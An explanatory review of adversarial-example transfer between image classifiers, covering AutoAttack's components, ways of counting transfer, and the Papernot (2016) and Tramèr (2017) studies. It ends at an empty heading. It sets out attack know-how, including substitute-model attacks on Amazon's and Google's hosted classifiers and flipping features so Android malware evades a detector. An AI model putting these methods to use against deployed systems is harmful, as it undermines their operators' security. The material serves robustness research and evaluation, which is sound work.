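# Do per-input adversarial attacks such as AutoAttack transfer between classifiers trained on the same dataset?

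## How AutoAttack works and how transfer is measured

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, with a small, deliberate change that makes a machine-learning classifier mislabel it, although a person would see little difference. An adversarial attack is the procedure that finds this change. The most effective attacks need full access to one classifier because they use its internal parameters to calculate, separately for each image, which small changes are most likely to make it mislabel the image. An attack transfers when the images it produces are also mislabeled by a different classifier, whose parameters the attack never used.

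Transfer matters for security because attackers seldom have the parameters of the system they want to fool, but they can often train or download a similar one. In 2016 and 2017, groups led by Nicolas Papernot and Florian Tramèr reported strong transfer between classifiers trained for the same task. Croce and Hein (2020) later introduced AutoAttack, now the standard test of a classifier's resistance to attack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Published transfer rates for attacks that, like AutoAttack, compute a new change for each image range from close to zero to close to 100%. Much of that variation comes from differences between models and between attacks, but some arises because papers divide different counts by different totals.

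### Adversarial examples and the budget

A classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ scores for an image, called logits, and predicts the class with the highest score. Let $g(x)$ be the logits for an image $x$, and suppose the classifier gives $x$ its correct label $c$. Croce and Hein define an adversarial example for that classifier as an image $z$ that lies within an allowed distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, called the budget, and whose highest score in $g(z)$ belongs to a class other than $c$. The usual distance for images is the $\ell_\infty$ norm of $z - x$, which is the largest change to any single colour value.

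Ordinary image files store colour values from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attack change each value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. This is the usual budget for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The usual budget for ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million larger training photographs in 1,000 classes, is 4/255.

Searching for $z$ directly is awkward, because a label either flips or does not. Attacks therefore maximise a loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the correct label:

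$$\max_{z}\; L(g(z), c) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \;\; z \in [0,1]^d$$

The last condition keeps the $d$ rescaled colour values between 0 and 1, the range of a real image. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because the classifier must give one particular wrong label chosen beforehand.

The formula uses only one classifier, $g$, and one image. The resulting change $z - x$ is a per-input perturbation (some papers write "input-specific" or "instance-specific"), and it is not guaranteed to have any effect when added to another image. A universal perturbation, by contrast, is one fixed change that fools the classifier on a large share of all images. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, sort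 perturbations by whether they carry over to other images and whether they carry over to other models. They describe input-specific perturbations as doing neither, but this can only mean that such perturbations are not designed to carry over. A change computed for one image on one model may well fool several other models on that image, but this has to be tested.

The attack runs on a source model, often called the surrogate, and the resulting images are then tested on a target model. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which the attacker has access to the source model's architecture, parameters and gradients but not the target's, and makes the images without querying the target. This excludes attacks that repeatedly query the target and adjust the image based on its outputs.

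### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

For a neural network, software can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image: for every colour value, which direction of change raises the loss, and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method, published by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy in 2015, uses this information once. It moves every colour value by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss:

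$$z = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(g(x), c)\big)$$

A gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of the image, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L(g(x^{(k)}), c)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the projection $P$ clips each colour value to the nearest value that is within $\epsilon$ of the original and inside the valid range. The search starts from either the original image or a random point within the budget.

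These older attacks already succeed nearly every time against an undefended classifier. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, attacked an undefended convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and recorded success rates of 95.08% for the single gradient step, 99.27% for PGD and 100% for AutoAttack. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to test defended models without tuning, because papers that proposed defences often tested them with a badly tuned PGD and so overstated their robustness. They ran it on 49 deterministic defended models from the literature. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them.

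AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order. The first is Auto-PGD (APGD), which uses the basic PGD step but adjusts the step size as it runs. The step size starts at $2\epsilon$, large enough to cross the whole permitted region. At set checkpoints (the first three are iterations 22, 41 and 57 in the standard 100-iteration run), the algorithm halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the previous checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found. APGD also adds momentum by giving the previous move a weight of one quarter in each new move.

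In this opening attack, APGD-CE, the loss is cross-entropy. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and correct class $y$ it is

$$\text{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. Maximising cross-entropy means driving that probability down. The loss has a known weakness. If a network is extremely confident, $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a defended CIFAR-10 model whose gradient vanished in almost every coordinate. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the logits by a constant, an operation that leaves every one of the model's decisions unchanged.

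Their remedy is the loss of the second attack, the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

The symbols $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ stand for the largest and third-largest logits. Take an image with logits 8, 5 and 2, the 8 belonging to the correct class: the loss is $-(8-5)/(8-2) = -0.5$. Multiply all the logits by ten and it is still $-0.5$, whereas the cross-entropy gradient would by then have all but disappeared. The loss lies between $-1$ and 0 while the classifier is right and turns positive once it is wrong. AutoAttack's standard version uses a targeted form:

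$$\text{Targeted-DLR} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

It runs APGD with this loss in turn against each of the nine wrong classes $t$ that score highest on the original image. The attack as a whole remains untargeted because reaching any of these classes counts as success.

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, whereas APGD tries to maximise the loss within the budget. Croce and Hein had already presented FAB in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). It approximates the boundary between the correct class and a wrong one by a flat surface, moves to that surface, pulls the result back towards the original image and repeats. An image counts as fooled if the smallest change FAB finds fits within the budget.

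Square Attack, the last attack in the sequence, uses random search instead of gradients. In each of up to 5,000 tries, it changes randomly placed square patches of the image, reads the classifier's scores, and keeps the change if it improves the attack's loss. Random search therefore works against defences that make gradients useless, intentionally or not, without making the classifier more robust.

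In its standard mode, AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, trying each one only on images where the earlier ones failed. Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, contrast this with an "individual" mode that runs all four on every image. Skipping the remaining attacks after one succeeds doesn't affect the robustness measurement, because one success is enough to show that the classifier isn't robust on that image, but it determines what kind of adversarial image AutoAttack produces.

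### Which attack makes the images

Croce and Hein's tables cover defended models, so they do not directly show how AutoAttack performs on an undefended one. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) reports that APGD with cross-entropy (APGD-CE) alone reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.78% to 0.00%. Run separately, FAB reduced it to 0.04% and Square Attack to 0.39%, but in AutoAttack's standard order neither would have run, because APGD-CE left no correctly classified images to attack. A transfer test that uses AutoAttack images computed on an undefended classifier therefore, in practice, measures the transfer of APGD-CE.

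At the customary budgets, this should hold for most undefended networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack pushes nearly all models without adversarial training (training on adversarial images) below 10% accuracy. It holds less well at very small budgets, at least on CIFAR-10. In the frequency-domain study by Lorenz and colleagues, AutoAttack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on every image at 4/255, but on 93.1% at 2/255, 49.6% at 1/255 and 12.3% at 0.5/255. At 1/255, about half the images withstood the whole sequence, so the later attacks ran on at least those images. On an undefended ImageNet network, the rate was still 96.9% at 0.5/255.

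*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each attack in AutoAttack contributes against defended models, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. On one adversarially trained network, APGD-CE reached a success rate of 28.6%, and adding the targeted DLR attack raised it to 32.2%. FAB and Square Attack added nothing further but increased the running time from 556 to 2,449 seconds. Results were similar on two other adversarially trained networks. But on a model whose defence relies on obscured gradients, the two APGD attacks reached 75.6%, FAB again added nothing, and Square Attack raised the total to 86.5%.

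In Croce and Hein's results, the first attack, APGD-CE, also failed almost completely against one CIFAR-10 model trained with an unusual loss. The model kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0.00% under the second attack, a targeted version of APGD that uses the DLR loss. Nearly all the successful images for that source model would therefore come from the second attack. The set contains many images from Square Attack only when a defence makes gradients unusable.

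The distinction matters for transfer because APGD and FAB stop in different places. FAB returns points on or very near the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the classifier's answer changes. Croce and Hein left FAB out of their tests on classifiers with a random component because a slight variation in the classifier would probably undo the change. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* supports their reasoning. Adding random noise to images from FAB and from DeepFool, a related attack, restored the undefended classifier's accuracy from below 1% to between 74% and 85%. A second classifier has its boundary in a slightly different place, so such images will probably transfer poorly. APGD continues after the label flips. In the software library Torchattacks, it keeps raising the loss for all its remaining steps and returns the latest version of the image that the classifier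 gets wrong. These images tend to lie well past the source model's boundary, which should make them more likely to fool another model, though experiments are needed to measure how much more likely.

However, AutoAttack does not select images for their chance of fooling other classifiers. Croce and Hein offered it as "the minimal test for any new defense", and such a test only needs images that fool the defended classifier. It is still used this way by RobustBench, a public leaderboard that reports the accuracy each defended classifier retains under AutoAttack. RobustBench ranks classifiers by their lowest known accuracy under attack, which is below the AutoAttack figure if another attack has fooled the classifier more often; for the top CIFAR-10 entry, both figures are 73.71%. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on models with hidden parameters, lists techniques researchers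 use to improve transfer, such as randomly resizing the image between steps or attacking several source models together. AutoAttack uses none of them except momentum, which APGD includes to steady its large early steps. A low transfer rate for AutoAttack is therefore not evidence that an attacker who aimed for transfer would fail.

AutoAttack replaces an image only when one of its four attacks succeeds. It returns an image unaltered if the source model already misclassified it or if all four attacks fail. This hardly affects the transfer figures when the source is undefended. With the first adversarially trained network in the study by Melis and colleagues, however, about two thirds of the set would come back unaltered, and a researcher who passed the whole set to a target model would be testing it mostly on clean images.

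### Ways of counting transfer

The simplest measure is the target model's error rate, the share of all images in the attacked set that it misclassifies. Some papers report the accuracy instead. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) calls this error rate "accuracy degradation", although it includes mistakes the target would have made without the attack. The paper's undefended target models misclassified on average 5.98% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 24.22% of clean ImageNet images, so an attack with no effect would score about 24% on ImageNet.

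For that reason they also report the rise in error over clean images. This removes the baseline error, but it is a net figure, because a perturbation can also correct a mistake. In their ImageNet tests, two of the weaker attacks left error slightly lower than on clean images.

A transfer rate in the stricter sense leaves out images that the target misclassified before the attack. Evaluations of attacks normally start from correctly labelled images, as Suya and colleagues observe, and many transfer studies require that both models labelled the clean image correctly:

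$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{\text{images that both models first had right and the target now gets wrong}}{\text{images that both models first had right}}$$

Some papers also require the adversarial image to have fooled the source model. Readers cannot tell from the name "attack success rate" which rule a paper uses. Melis and colleagues, for instance, divide by all test images.

For targeted attacks, transfer can also be measured by the targeted match, the share of images to which the target model assigns the attacker's chosen label. It can't exceed the share assigned any wrong label, and is often far smaller, because two models can give the same image different wrong labels.

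The last measure divides the transfer rate by the attack's white-box success rate on the target, which is the share of images on which the same attack fools the target when computed directly on it. An adversarially trained target resists even a direct attack on many images, so a low transfer rate against it may reflect that resistance more than any difference between the two models. The division corrects for this, and it barely changes the rate for an undefended target, where white-box success is close to 100%.

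A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. A researcher has 1,000 test images, a source model A and a partly defended target model B. A labels 940 of the clean images correctly, B labels 930 correctly, and both are right on 900. The researcher runs a targeted attack on A, using software that, like AutoAttack's, returns an image unaltered if the attack fails. The attack makes A mislabel 800 of the 900 images that both models originally labeled correctly. B mislabels 200 of those 800, including 18 to which it gives the label the attacker chose. B also repeats its 70 original mistakes and makes no others. The same attack computed directly on B would have made it mislabel 600 of the 900.

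| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the target | 270 / 1,000 | 27.0% |
| Rise in error over clean images | (270 − 70) / 1,000 | 20.0 points |
| Transfer rate, images B first had right | 200 / 930 | 21.5% |
| Transfer rate, images both first had right | 200 / 900 | 22.2% |
| Transfer rate, same images, only those that fooled A | 200 / 800 | 25.0% |
| Targeted match, images both first had right | 18 / 900 | 2.0% |
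| Transfer rate divided by B's white-box success | (200 / 900) / (600 / 900) | 33.3% |

Every row describes the same 1,000 answers from B. If a paper gives the target's clean accuracy, the first four measures can be roughly converted into one another. For example, dividing the rise in error (20.0) by the clean accuracy (93.0) gives the 21.5% in the third row, provided that few original mistakes became correct answers. The targeted match cannot be converted this way.

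The row that counts only images that fooled the source needs the most caution, because its denominator depends on how often the attack fooled the source. If the attack had fooled A on only 250 of the 900 shared images, and B had still misclassified 200 of those 250, the rate in that row would rise from 25% to 80%, while every other figure in the table would stay the same.

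## Papernot et al. (2016): strong transfer between simple classifiers of digits

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples and first reported that they transfer, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make one network misclassify an image, and found that some of the altered images also fooled networks with different layer sizes or training images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that models fooled by the same image often agree on the wrong label. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) extended the comparison to five learning techniques, some of which have little in common with neural networks.

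### The digits, the classifiers and the attacks

All the experiments used MNIST, a dataset of greyscale handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Some of the five classification techniques have no gradient for an attack to follow, so the attack varied by technique.

| Technique | How it labels a digit | How the attack changes the digit | Setting within a technique | Setting between techniques |
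|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | Many layers of weighted sums and non-linear functions | One fast gradient sign step | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Logistic regression | One weighted sum of the pixels per class | One fast gradient sign step | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Nearest neighbour | Copies the label of the most similar training image | One fast gradient sign step on a smoothed version of the classifier | 0.3 | 0.25 |
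| Linear support vector machine | One weighted sum per class, with boundaries as far as possible from the training images | A shift directly against the correct class's weights | 1.5 | 5 |
| Decision tree | A series of yes-or-no tests on single pixels | Alters the tested pixels until the answers lead to another class | none | none |

For the fast gradient sign method, the settings limit how much each pixel can change, on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 0.25 is about eight times the 8/255 now customary for CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues had also used 0.25, and justified it on the grounds that nearly every pixel in a digit image is either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digit after each pixel has changed by a quarter of the range. For the support vector machine, the setting is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A length of 5, spread evenly over 784 pixels, is about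 0.18 per pixel.

Papernot and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, they divided the training images into five groups of 10,000 and trained one model per group with each of five techniques, for a total of 25 models. They attacked each model on all 10,000 test images and tested the resulting adversarial images on the other four models of the same technique. These models shared no training images, which makes transfer harder than if they had been trained on the same images. In the second experiment, they trained one model per technique on the full 50,000 images and tested each model's adversarial images on the other four models and on an ensemble that outputs the most common label among the five.

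Papernot et al. define the transfer rate as the share of adversarial images crafted against one model that another model misclassifies. This includes images that failed to fool the first model, since the published tables also give each model's error on its own adversarial images, which would always be 100% if failures were excluded. The rate also counts digits that the target misclassified before the attack, so it is the target's error rate on the adversarial images. A linear classifier that Szegedy and colleagues trained on MNIST misclassified 7.4% of clean test digits. Errors at that level would hardly affect a transfer rate of 94% but could account for most of a rate of 10%.

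### Transfer within one technique

Transfer rates were highest for logistic regression, where more than 94% of the images computed on one model also fooled the other, for every pair of models. For neural networks, the rate was at least 49%. The other three techniques showed a wider gap between a model's error on its own adversarial images and its error on those computed on other models of the same technique. The rates include images that failed to fool their source model, but this makes little difference here because Papernot and colleagues tuned the attacks until nearly every image fooled its source.

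Why logistic regression should come out so high is fairly clear from an argument that Goodfellow and colleagues had already made. Let $w$ be the weights by which a linear model favours some wrong class over the right one, so that $w^\top x$ measures how strongly image $x$ points to the wrong class. Adding a change $\eta$ gives

$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

If each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation that most raises the score for the wrong class is $\eta = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(w)$. For an image with $n$ pixels and weights with an average absolute value of $m$, it raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. Each pixel contributes little, but there are hundreds of pixels and their contributions all raise the score.

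The same change shifts the score of a second model with weights $w'$ by $w'^\top \eta$, which is positive whenever the two sets of weights agree closely enough. Suppose that all weights have size $m$ and that the two models' weights have the same sign at 70% of the pixels. The change then raises the second model's score at those pixels and lowers it at the other 30%, so the score rises 40% as much as the first model's. With 784 pixels and a budget of 0.25, the score rises by about 196$m$ on the source and 78$m$ on the target. With a budget of 8/255, it rises by about 25$m$ and 10$m$. A large budget can therefore move an image across the target's boundary even when the two models' weights agree only loosely.

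Logistic regression models trained on different samples of the same digits probably agree much better than that. Topcuoglu and Lunsford (2021), in *CY 7790, Lecture 6*, the notes of a university seminar that discussed the study, suggest that the rates are probably high because a linear model comes out much the same each time it is trained. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks, too, resemble the linear classifier that one would learn from the same data. They tested this with images computed on a maxout network, a type of deep network built from linear pieces. When both the maxout network and a linear classifier misread an image, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The maxout network and a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to images close to a stored pattern, did so 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour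 explains a significant part of transfer, though not all of it. A year later, in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues set out to measure how much of the space of adversarial changes two models have in common.

Linearity also weakens the sense in which these attacks are per-input. The attack on the support vector machine turns an image $x$ of class $k$ into

$$x^* = x - \epsilon \cdot \frac{w_k}{\|w_k\|}$$

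where $w_k$ holds the weights for class $k$. The change does not depend on $x$ at all, so every 7 receives the same one. For logistic regression with ten classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $\sum_j p_j w_j - w_y$, and the image enters only through the ten probabilities $p_j$. The logistic regression rates above 94% therefore describe changes much closer to a fixed pattern for each digit than anything AutoAttack computes on a deep network.

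Goodfellow and colleagues had a result for deep networks that is consistent with the 49%. They trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST from different random seeds and combined their answers. The combined classifier misclassified 87.9% of single-step adversarial images computed on one member with a perturbation budget of 0.25, compared with 91.1% of those computed on all twelve.

### Transfer between techniques

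In the second experiment, the decision tree was the easiest target, with error rates between 47.20% and 89.29% depending on which model the adversarial images were crafted against. The neural network was the hardest, with rates between 0.82% and 38.27%. Both upper figures are white-box results rather than transfer, because the images were crafted against the same model they were tested on.

Transfer depended heavily on direction. The tree misclassified at least 47.20% of the images computed on the network, whereas the network misclassified 0.82% of those computed on the tree, the lowest rate in the whole matrix. Part of the gap comes from the size of the changes. Papernot and colleagues adjusted the other attacks to make changes of similar total size, 11.5% on average by their measure, but the attack on the tree alters only a few pixels and its changes averaged 1.05%. Changing a few pixels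 has little effect on a network that sums over hundreds of them, while changing every pixel easily alters the output of a tree that tests single pixels against thresholds.

Adversarial images made using logistic regression transferred better than those made using the neural network to every target except the network itself. They fooled the ensemble in 44.14% of cases, the highest rate from any source. Voting among five quite different models offered limited protection, since an image that fools the three weaker ones can decide the vote.

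The low transfer rates into the neural network reflect a weak attack as well as any difference between the models. At a budget of 0.25, one gradient step computed directly on the network fooled it on only 38.27% of the images. Goodfellow and colleagues had reached 89.4% on their maxout network with the same attack and budget, and the five networks in the first experiment, each trained on a fifth of the digits, misclassified nearly all of the adversarial images computed on them at 0.3. An iterated attack computed directly on the network would have fooled it far more often, but this matrix doesn't show whether it would have improved transfer from the other four techniques.

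### The attacks on Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers whose parameters they could not see. They uploaded the MNIST training images to Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services, each of which trained and hosted a classifier of about 92% accuracy. They then asked each service to label 100 test digits and trained a substitute model on the answers. They moved each digit a small step in the direction to which the substitute was most sensitive, asked for labels again and retrained, doubling the set each round. Three rounds took 800 queries. Single-step adversarial images with a budget of 0.3, computed on a logistic regression substitute, then fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. With a neural network as the substitute, the rates were 87.44% and 84.50%, rising to 96.78% and 97.17% after 6,400 queries. The researchers later found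 in Amazon's documentation that its service used logistic regression, so the 96.19% is another case of transfer between two logistic regression models. Google did not disclose its technique. Adding adversarial images to the training data of Google's classifier did not help, as images from a new substitute still fooled it 94.2% of the time after three rounds.

The attack worked even with substitutes that copied their targets poorly. In tests on the researchers' own models, substitutes trained this way, with some refinements to save queries, gave the same label as the target on roughly 77% to 83% of test digits, and on only 48% when the target was a decision tree. Two competent digit classifiers trained separately would agree more often. That such rough copies produced transfer rates around 90% suggests that the large perturbation budget and the simple targets explain much of the transfer.

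### How much depends on the size of the change

Szegedy and colleagues had already run something close to a controlled test of how the size of the change affects transfer. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained two networks of different layer sizes on one half and a third network on the other. For each network, they computed the smallest change to each test digit that fooled it, then tested the altered digits on the other two networks. They then enlarged every change, without altering its direction, from a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1. The table shows the target's error rate, with one figure for each direction of transfer.

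| Source and target | Smallest change | Enlarged change |
|---|---|---|
| Same training images, different layer sizes | 26.2% and 6.25% | 98% and 96% |
| Different training images, same layer sizes | 5.9% and 8.2% | 43% and 27% |
| Different training images, different layer sizes | 5.1% and 8.2% | 22% and 50% |
| Random noise of the same size, for comparison | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

White-box success was 100% throughout. Making the change about two thirds larger raised transfer between networks with the same training images from 6% to 96% in one direction. The smallest changes, like FAB's, stop at the source's decision boundary. Random noise of the larger size did almost nothing, so the direction of the change also matters. The fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.25 or 0.3 moves each pixel by up to three times the larger amount in this table, so transfer rates of 49% and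 above between networks with no training images in common are about what one would expect.

The study shows that classifiers of the same type, trained on separate samples of one dataset, can share most of their adversarial images when the images are small and the changes large. This holds firmly for logistic regression and reasonably well for the networks. It does not show that AutoAttack images computed on a deep network at 8/255 would transfer as well, because those changes are about a tenth of the size, they are fitted to one model's loss over up to a hundred steps, and the models are far less linear. Topcuoglu and Lunsford also point out that MNIST is an easy dataset and that transfer needs checking on others. On ImageNet, later researchers found much lower rates for some attacks.

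Papernot and colleagues describe transfer between techniques as strong but uneven, and their matrix supports this. Their broader conclusion, that existing machine-learning methods are generally vulnerable to such attacks whatever their structure, goes well beyond these results. They base it on attacks against two commercial services, both trained on MNIST. One used logistic regression, and the researchers guessed that the other used a similarly shallow model. The hardest target in their matrix was the deep neural network, the only one of the five techniques that resembles the classifiers now used for photographs.

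## Tramèr et al. (2017): how much adversarial space two models share

There is usually more than one small change to an image that will make a classifier mislabel it. The more independent directions these changes span, the more likely it is that some of them will also fool a second model. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues counted these directions, tested how many also worked on a second model, and measured how far apart the models' decision boundaries lie.

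### Finding many directions at once

"Independent" here means orthogonal. The directions are at right angles to each other, so none contains any part of another. A digit image with 784 pixels can have at most 784 such directions. A gradient step uses only the one in which the loss rises fastest. The gradient-aligned adversarial subspace method (GAAS) finds more by accepting directions in which the loss rises more slowly.

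The method treats the loss near an image as a flat slope with gradient $g$, so that a change $r$ raises the loss by $g^\top r$. Suppose the label flips once the loss has risen by $\gamma$, and changes may have a Euclidean length of at most $\epsilon$. The largest number of orthogonal changes that each raise the loss by at least $\gamma$ is then

$$k = \min\left\{ \left\lfloor \left( \frac{\epsilon \, \|g\|_2}{\gamma} \right)^2 \right\rfloor, \; d \right\}$$

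where $d$ is the number of pixels and $\epsilon \|g\|_2$ is the rise from a full step along the gradient. If that step raises the loss three times as much as necessary, there is room for nine directions. The square comes from Pythagoras' theorem, which limits how much of the gradient a set of orthogonal directions can share out. Since nobody knows $\gamma$ in advance, Tramèr and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the most changes the model really did mislabel.

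Take an image with four pixels, where the gradient is $g = (1, 1, 1, 1)$, the longest allowed change is 1, and the label flips when the loss has risen by 1. The gradient has length 2, so a full step raises the loss by 2, and the formula gives $2^2 = 4$ directions:

$$r_1 = \tfrac12(1,1,1,-1), \quad r_2 = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,1), \quad r_3 = \tfrac12(1,-1,1,1), \quad r_4 = \tfrac12(-1,1,1,1)$$

The four directions each have length 1, are at right angles to one another, and raise the loss by 1. If the loss had to rise by 1.5 to flip the label, only one direction would fit. Doubling the allowed length would then make room for all four again.

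Now suppose a second model does not use the last pixel, so its gradient is $(1, 1, 1, 0)$, and its label also flips when its loss rises by 1. The four changes raise its loss by 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so only $r_1$ changes its label. The full gradient step computed on the first model also raises the second model's loss by 1.5, so it transfers. Two models can therefore have similar gradients and still share few of the other adversarial directions.

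Transfer depends on the length of the second model's gradient as well as the angle between the two gradients. If the second model's gradient were twice as long, all four changes would fool it. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) reports both effects in experiments on telling 8s from 9s. The changes computed on two models were more alike when the models' gradients were better aligned, but transfer also depended on the size of the target's gradients.

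The word "subspace" in the method's name is imprecise, because reversing one of these changes lowers the loss instead of raising it, and the unchanged image is still labeled correctly. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) therefore suggest in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that the mislabeled region around an image is better described as a cone, which widens as the budget grows.

### Shared directions in digits and malware

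For the digits, Tramèr and colleagues used one pair of fully connected networks, with the target deeper than the source, and one pair of convolutional networks, the type then standard for photographs. Changes could have a length of up to 5, which is nearly six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget if spread evenly across the pixels. The transfer rates count only images that both models classified correctly before the change and that fooled the source after it.

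| MNIST networks | Transfer rate, single gradient-aligned change | Orthogonal changes that fool the source | Of these, also fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 94% | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | 69% | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The counts are averages per image. The figure in the paper's abstract, an adversarial space of about 25 dimensions, comes from the fully connected pair. The convolutional networks shared about two dimensions, and 15% of their directions transferred, compared with 56% for the fully connected pair.

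Random changes drawn from the space that the directions span fooled the models more often than those counts suggest. They fooled the convolutional source 80% of the time and the target 63% of the time. For the fully connected networks, the rates were 99% and 89%. A likely reason can be seen in the four-pixel example, where an equal mixture of $r_1$ to $r_4$ is the gradient step itself, which transfers even though three of the four directions do not.

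The malware experiment used DREBIN, a collection of Android apps, which Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 1,000 yes-or-no features per app. Since these features can only be flipped, the researchers ranked them by their influence on the source network and sorted the most influential into separate groups of up to ten, so that flipping one group is independent of flipping another. At least one group worked for 89% of the apps. On average, 42 groups fooled the source and 22 of those also fooled the target, whereas flipping ten features at random had no effect. The researchers did not check that the altered apps still worked as malware, so the result is more about the classifiers than about any usable attack.

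In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) dispute the count for digits. They point out that the GAAS changes push many pixels below 0 or above 1, and that the experiment then clipped those pixels back into range. Clipping reduces the angles between the changes, especially on MNIST, where most pixels are already fully black or white and can move in only one direction. When they repeated the procedure on 100 digits, no pair of changes was still exactly orthogonal, and they call the resulting subspaces ill-defined. Their own search, which keeps every pixel in range, found fewer than 30 orthogonal directions for more than 95% of digits, though on different networks.

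The objection is valid for the number 25, which is best read as "many" for the fully connected pair. It does not affect the transfer rates, because whether a clipped image fools the target does not depend on its angle to the others.

### The distance between two boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues then measured the models' decision boundaries directly. Starting from an image $x$, they moved in a straight line along a direction $d$ until the model's answer changed, and recorded the distance:

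$$D_d(f, x) = \min\{\, t > 0 : f(x + t\,d) \neq f(x) \,\}$$

The gap between two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ along the same line is $|D_d(f_1, x) - D_d(f_2, x)|$. Tramèr et al. used lines towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image of another class, and towards a random point that the model assigned to another class. The models were a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a deep network.

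For most pairs of models and most directions, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either boundary. Along the line to the nearest image of another class, for example, the logistic regression model's boundary was about 4 from the image, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 of that boundary. The models had therefore learned similar boundaries in general, not just in adversarial directions. The exception was adversarial directions computed on the support vector machine, where the gaps were much larger. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to their implementation of the support vector machine, which trains a separate classifier for each digit against the rest.

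In the adversarial direction, the deep network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and the distance between its boundary and that of another undefended network was 0.32. A change of about 1.96 would therefore usually cross both boundaries, and the attack's changes had length 5. When the target was adversarially trained, the distance between the boundaries grew only to 0.63, so the attack's changes were still easily long enough to cross both.

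An attack that searches for the smallest change stops at a distance of about 1.64. It selects a direction in which the source model's boundary is close, so the target's boundary is more likely to be slightly farther away than slightly nearer, in which case the image falls just short of it. The digit experiment by Szegedy and colleagues fits these distances surprisingly well. Their smallest changes had a total length of about 1.7 and seldom transferred, while the enlarged changes had a length of about 2.8 and nearly always fooled networks trained on the same images.

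On this account, APGD should transfer better than FAB, which stops at the boundary. But the small gap of 0.32 is an average along lines set by one gradient step, and a different attack may follow lines where the two boundaries are much further apart.

One of the paper's less successful methods uses a solver to find adversarial examples. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, is exactly linear in a small region around each image, so a solver can search that region for a misclassified point without approximation. On the fully connected source network, it found one for 93% of the digits, but only 17% of the resulting images transferred, compared with 95% for a plain gradient step between the same two networks. For 70% of the digits, none of the directions that fooled the source worked on the target. Part of the failure is probably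 that the solver accepts any point where a wrong class scores highest, even if the point is barely past the source's decision boundary. The solver also relies on details of the source's linear region that another network need not share. The experiment does not separate these two explanations. The difference matters for AutoAttack because APGD continues past the boundary but also fits its changes closely to one model.

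### When transfer must happen, and when it need not

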